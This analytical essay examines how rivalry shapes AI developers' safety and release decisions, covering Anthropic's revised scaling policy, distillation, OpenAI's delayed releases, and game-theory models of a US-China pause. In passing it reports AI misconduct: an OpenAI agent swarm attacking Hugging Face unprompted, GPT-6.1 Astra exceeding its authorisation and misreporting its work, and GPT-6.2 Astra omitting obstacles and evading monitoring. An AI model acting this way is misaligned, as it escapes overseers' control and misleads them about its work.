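Anthropic also argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet,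 but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on what a company can do at the frontier that it couldn't do a few months behind it. Safety researchers need access to the newest models, because some faults may appear only in more capable ones. But they don't all need to work for a company that builds them. UK AISI, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview without training it. Outsiders would find it much harder to study how a fault develops during training, so a developer probably has to do that part of the research.

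The evidence on influence is mixed. Because the NSA relied on Mythos, Anthropic had more bargaining power in its dispute with the Pentagon than it would have had with a weaker model, but the Pentagon still declared the company a supply-chain risk.

A company can also stay at the frontier without releasing its best model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The argument therefore supports developing a frontier model much more strongly than selling one without adequate safeguards. But development and sales are connected, because revenue from one model helps pay for the next.

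One objection is that a conditional promise is worth much less than an unconditional one. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the new policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text had clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one. The commenter has a point, since competitors and the public could rely only on what the company had published. But a promise that the company would abandon under pressure would also have been misleading, so it was better to change the text than to keep it.

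Another problem is that the argument could justify going ahead at almost any level of danger, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival. Several companies could each believe they were the responsible one and stay in the race to restrain the others.

Suppose that without the careful company, the other developers have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The company's research and influence reduce that risk by 2 percentage points, but its own models add 1 point. If its presence doesn't affect how fast the others work, the total falls to 9%, and it should stay. If competition with it makes the others hurry and adds another 1.5 points, the total rises to 10.5%, and the world would be safer without it. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, and the company making the estimate has a financial interest in the answer.

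Anthropic's requirement to publish the benefits of going ahead offers some protection against wishful thinking. The protection would be stronger if the company also said beforehand which benefits it expected. Outsiders could then check a year later whether it had shared the research and helped to pass the rules it used to justify continuing to compete.

### When a rival is a reason to hold back

Rivalry can also give a company a reason to release less, or more slowly. Once a model is on sale, a rival can use distillation to copy some of its abilities. A rough estimate is that distillation closes about half of the American lead over China, so a company that releases its best model to everyone may be shortening its own lead.

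A staged release can delay a rival's copying of a new model's abilities. Suppose a rival needs three months of access to copy the most dangerous one. If the company gives the model only to 40 trusted organisations for the first four months, the rival gets the ability seven months after the launch instead of three, provided none of the 40 leaks access. Defenders gain four more months to fix their systems, but the company loses four months of wider sales, and smaller organisations have to wait for a tool that might help them.

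Developers can also make copying harder after a release. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Anthropic's policy has linked such protection to a model's capability. In October 2024, it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models from distillation, on the grounds that they had not reached dangerous levels of ability.

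A rival's armed forces may also use a released model directly. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for military work. Meta prohibited military use in its terms, but couldn't enforce them on a model anyone could download. A company that keeps a model's parameters private can at least close suspicious accounts. This is a strong reason not to publish the parameters of a model with serious military uses, but it hardly matters if equally good open-weight models already exist.

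A rival could get around all these restrictions by stealing the model's parameters. Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research protect them against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Under this recommendation, developers that all belonged to such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. A company needs more security when its rivals are more hostile and less accountable.

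One company's security does less good if others have similar models and protect them badly. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a collective-action problem. Suppose three American companies have equally good models, and a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 49%. If one company reduces its own risk to 5%, that chance falls to 39%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%.

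Google is therefore right that security works much better when everyone adopts it. But in this example, one company's effort still makes a theft noticeably less likely. That effort would make no difference only if the thief were certain to succeed elsewhere. When Google accepts weaker security because others protect similar models no better, it should have good evidence that stronger security would achieve very little.

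Most of these reasons existed before the rival's announcement. The company in the ministry's country should have protected its model from theft in January as well as February. But if the rival's new model shows signs of having learned from that model's answers, the announcement is evidence that the existing protections aren't working. That would justify stronger security and perhaps a slower release. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told Axios that the prospect of similar models elsewhere made better safety practices more urgent, The Free Press Journal reported.

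The ministry should ask whether the rival could copy the home company's next model, and how long its own analysts would need to prepare, before it presses the company to publish that model early. An early release could give the rival's forces a better model before the ministry's logistics officers have learned to use it.

### Four release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has both hurried releases and held them back, but it is often hard to tell how much its rivals influenced either decision.

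In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. This is the clearest statement of a reaction among the four, because the chief executive himself connected the change of dates to a rival. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at the end of that month, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around then. The release is therefore not evidence that OpenAI moved a date. Altman didn't mention safety tests in his statement, and a company can sometimes release a product earlier without testing it less.

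Better evidence on testing came that April, when the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with several months for an earlier model. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and the shorter time alone doesn't show how many faults the testers missed.

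In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it couldn't take the weights back after publishing them. Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, at almost the same time. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid an unfavourable comparison, but that is a guess based only on the dates.

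OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in August. Its researchers had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They found that this version was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and that it increased the biological abilities available from open-weight models slightly at most. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. This was a fairly careful marginal-risk argument, because OpenAI tested the dangerous abilities directly. The comparison with rivals' models helped to justify the release, although Altman had not given those models as a reason for the delay.

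In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in an internal memo, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI was reacting to Google, but moving people from advertising to the main product doesn't weaken safety.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the company planned to release it later in the month but moved it up because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, since the model had been in development for months. The report and her statement are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that OpenAI cut its safety tests.

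In September 2026, while competing closely with Anthropic, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Companies therefore don't always give in to commercial pressure, at least when they have recently had serious incidents and face close public attention.

The delay lasted less than two months. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, but reported no evidence that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

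The new model's test results don't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of OpenAI's reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. The quoted results compare GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6, the older public model, so it may still have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1. A published comparison with GPT-6.1 would show whether OpenAI had met its own standard or accepted a lower one.

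In its November essay, OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and calls for safety standards that all developers would share. If rivals had to follow the same standards, a company would lose less by delaying an unsafe model.

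## Whether rivalry rules out slowing down

OpenAI wants all developers to follow the same safety standards. Some people in the industry go further and want all frontier model development to slow down. American officials answer that slowing down would be too risky for the United States while China carries on.

### The "unilateral disarmament" objection

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown on 23 September 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States. He accepted that AI brings risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. President Trump has argued that American restrictions would benefit China. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China led, "nothing else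 would matter".

The objection has three parts. The American lead is short, about four to eight months by the testing institutes' measurements. China won't stop because the United States does. The side that slows down suffers all the harm of falling behind, while everyone shares any gain in safety. If the danger comes from whoever has the most capable models, a leader that waits longer than its lead only changes which country creates the danger.

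If its rival continues at the usual speed, a leader that slows down can delay the world's best models by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped, the Chinese would catch up in seven months. If the Americans went at half speed, the Chinese would catch up in 14 months, but the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the best models would arrive at most seven months late.

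But this assumes that China would keep its usual speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese progress fell to three quarters of its usual speed while American progress fell to half, the lead would last 28 months and slowing down would gain 14 months. The three-quarters figure is invented, but if distillation really closes about half of the gap that American computing power would otherwise create, China's speed must depend to some extent on American progress.

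The Trump administration has also held back American companies. According to Fortune (2026), its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies could keep developing new models, so this was not the kind of slowdown that Stanley rejected. Still, officials evidently accept some delays when they think a model is dangerous enough, even with China close behind.

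The objection applies most to a slowdown by one country. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, though he also wants Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. The people in the industry who started the debate had asked for something different from Sanders's bill.

### What the letter and Amodei ask for

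In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. The signatories warned that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They wanted "the option to buy time" to deal with the risks, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. But they said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted.

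The signatories therefore accept much of the objection, agreeing that rivalry makes it very hard to slow down alone. But Stanley concludes that the United States should keep going, while the signatories want to build the means to slow down together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording and called slowing down "in everyone's interest".

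In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI has begun to speed up its own development. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the dangers.

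A seven-month lead is too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures lengthened the lead, American companies could slow down for longer, but the more ambitious steps would still require other countries to take part.

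| Step | Where it comes from | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same access as employees | Amodei's September essay | One company can do this alone |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next one | Amodei's November essay | One company can start, but he wants a law for all |
| Develop the tools to slow the frontier | The letter | The American government can start, but the effort is international |
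| Agree safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Amodei's September essay | Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help |
| Slow the whole frontier | The letter | All the leading companies and countries |
| Agree limits with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause | Amodei's September essay | The United States, other democracies and China |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Yet Anthropic has begun to slow down a little on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month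 lead. The delay probably helps OpenAI more than any Chinese company, because OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor.

Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their research. For a company that adopted three new models a year, this would add up to six to nine months of waiting a year, compared with six weeks under Anthropic's 14-day wait. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But few companies would accept the longer wait unless their competitors had to do the same.

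### What own-programme focus implies

Keeping to one's own programme doesn't automatically support either side of the debate over slowing down. A company following this policy wouldn't treat a rival's lead as a reason to speed up, or a rival's refusal to stop as a reason to reject a slowdown. But it also wouldn't treat a rival's slowdown as a reason to slow down itself. If the rival laboratory in the ministry's example stopped training new models, the home company would carry on as planned.

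A company can still slow down for reasons of its own. Amodei's two reasons are mainly about what AI systems do and would apply even if China had no AI companies. If a company's agents attack computers that nobody told them to attack, it should find out why before it trains more capable ones. Whether a company that keeps to its own programme would do this depends on the programme. If it had planned to train a larger model every four months, with no exception for failed safety tests, keeping to the plan would mean continuing to train.

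An agreement to slow down together is harder to fit into the policy, because each side would slow down in response to the other and could speed up again if the other cheated. The ministry could write this condition into its programme in advance, for example by limiting the home company's training runs while inspectors confirm that the rival is doing the same. It would then be keeping to its programme, but the programme's dates would depend on the rival. Such an agreement is worth having only if both sides would keep to it. There are two recent formal models of when they would.

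### When a state would pause in its own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically valuable thinking. A safe win is worth 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but its win would carry no risk of catastrophe.

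Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and a safe loss is worth nothing. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, so it can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, in which case each state prefers to pause if the other does. If the other state races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% and still leaves most of the risk of catastrophe, so the state will pause only if C is above about 8.9.

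The paper's formulas give these thresholds for other cases:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, but a safe loser gets 0.3 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| The same as the first case, but with twice the uncertainty about who will win | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader, with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Always | C above 1.4 |
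| Follower in that race | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

In the first case, the disarmament objection is right if C is below 1.6, because each state then races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause only if it is sure enough that the other will too. The more a government fears a catastrophe, the less sure it has to be. At C = 2 it would have to be about 79% sure, and at C = 5 about 20% is enough.

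A large lead makes it easier to pause first. The leader in the table pauses if C is above 1.4, whatever the follower does, and the follower also pauses if C is above 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses while the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

The New Indian Express column reads Amodei's essay as a plan for this situation. It objects that in the model a follower stops racing because it fears a catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. The formulas support this, since doubling the lead slightly raises the follower's threshold for stopping, from 3.6 to 4.1. But the longer lead also makes a racing follower much less likely to win. If the leader pauses, doubling the lead cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. Chip controls could therefore make a one-sided slowdown safer without persuading China to join it.

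Much of the result depends on what counts as a pause in the model. There, if both states pause, one of them still gets a safe superintelligence and the full prize. This kind of pause is closer to careful development than to a ban. Governments would be harder to persuade to pause if they expected to give up the technology.

C also represents how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing, but most of the polls and policies they cite are American or British and provide little evidence about Beijing. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

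### When rivals would keep to a safe pace

The states in that model decide only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

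Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, that safety research moves at half their top speed, and that the firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster stays the same however far they get ahead of safety research. Keeping pace with safety research is then worth five times a year's current profits to each firm. Racing is worth 6.7 times a year's current profits if it causes a disaster every 20 years on average, but only 3.3 times if it causes one every five years. Both firms are better off at the safe pace if racing causes a disaster more than once every ten years on average. If safety research moved at 80% of their top speed, that threshold would rise from ten years to 25.

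Rival firms may still not slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race if the danger is low. At an intermediate level, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead would rather wait. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but in one version of the model racing can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

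In this model, the follower races to catch up, while the leader eventually pauses until either the follower or safety research has caught up with it. If the firms draw level at a safe point, both then keep pace with safety research. China's refusal to stop would therefore not make pacing impossible, but the leader may have to give up its lead, which American officials want to avoid.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing the other's progress. If the safe pace is half speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed for four months gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed work, and a firm that can hide this for eight months gains a lead of four.

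In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their profits, so firms that also cared about harm to the public would slow down more readily. But the firms in the model know exactly how far they can go without risk, which nobody knows about real AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government may be less willing than a company to let a rival catch up.

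A government that agreed to slow down would also have to check whether its rival was complying. The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei's evaluators could tell the difference inside American companies, but to reassure both governments, Chinese companies would need similar inspectors, and each side would have to trust the other's.

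### Who gains from talk of a race

Critics argue that AI companies promote the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking a larger military AI budget. Both won large defence contracts in the same period, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case.

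The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

These examples are good evidence that companies use China to argue for whatever they already want, but weaker evidence that the argument won the contracts, because the Pentagon might have bought Palantir's software anyway. Companies also use the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology.

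A company that would profit from a race has a reason to warn of one whether or not it exists, so its warning should barely change a minister's estimate in either direction. The minister needs evidence from people with less to gain. The institutes' measurements confirm that Chinese models are close behind, but not that China is racing towards AGI. Transformer points out that China's AI Plus guidelines don't mention AGI. It adds that Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese company Zhipu raised about $2 billion before and during its stock market launch.

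The people who want to slow down have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for the race to slow down. Limits on speed could protect Anthropic's position. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation it says has close links with Anthropic. Dismissing arguments on the basis of interest alone would exclude almost everyone in this debate.

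Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the claim "if we slow down, China won't" is not based on facts. Chinese AI companies are among the most heavily regulated in the world and need official approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This shows that Beijing will hold its companies back for some purposes. But Bessent says China is buying few H200s because it wants to build its own chips, which doesn't suggest that it wants to slow AI down. Graylin also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only two to three months. If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for even less time before China caught up.

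*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But it argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, because Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. That is also a fair criticism of Stanley and Trump, because the third part of their objection depends on how much a country loses by falling behind, and a few months' delay in most uses of AI would do it very little harm.

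### What China has said

Chinese officials have welcomed talks with the United States. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesman announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone four days later. He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

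Neither spokesman offered to slow Chinese development, and Xi had called for superiority in AI the year before. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The newspaper's complaint has some basis. Amodei wants China to join a slowdown while the United States denies it advanced chips, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower needs to fear a catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will pause. China might be more willing if it got something in return, such as access to safety research or better chips. Better chips, however, would shorten the American lead.

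### Where the US-China dialogue stands

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described the plans in a speech in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments will need to make their companies report serious incidents and agree which ones to pass on before the channel can work.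 Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

When the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, Bessent said on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Days earlier, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations. Neither article mentions a limit on the speed of development or confirms that the dialogue met in November as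 planned.

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either government whether the other had slowed down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see that before they can keep to a safe pace. Exchanging test methods might help more. If Chinese and American testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their own countries' models, both governments might fear a catastrophe enough to want a pause, and they would then need less trust to agree on one.
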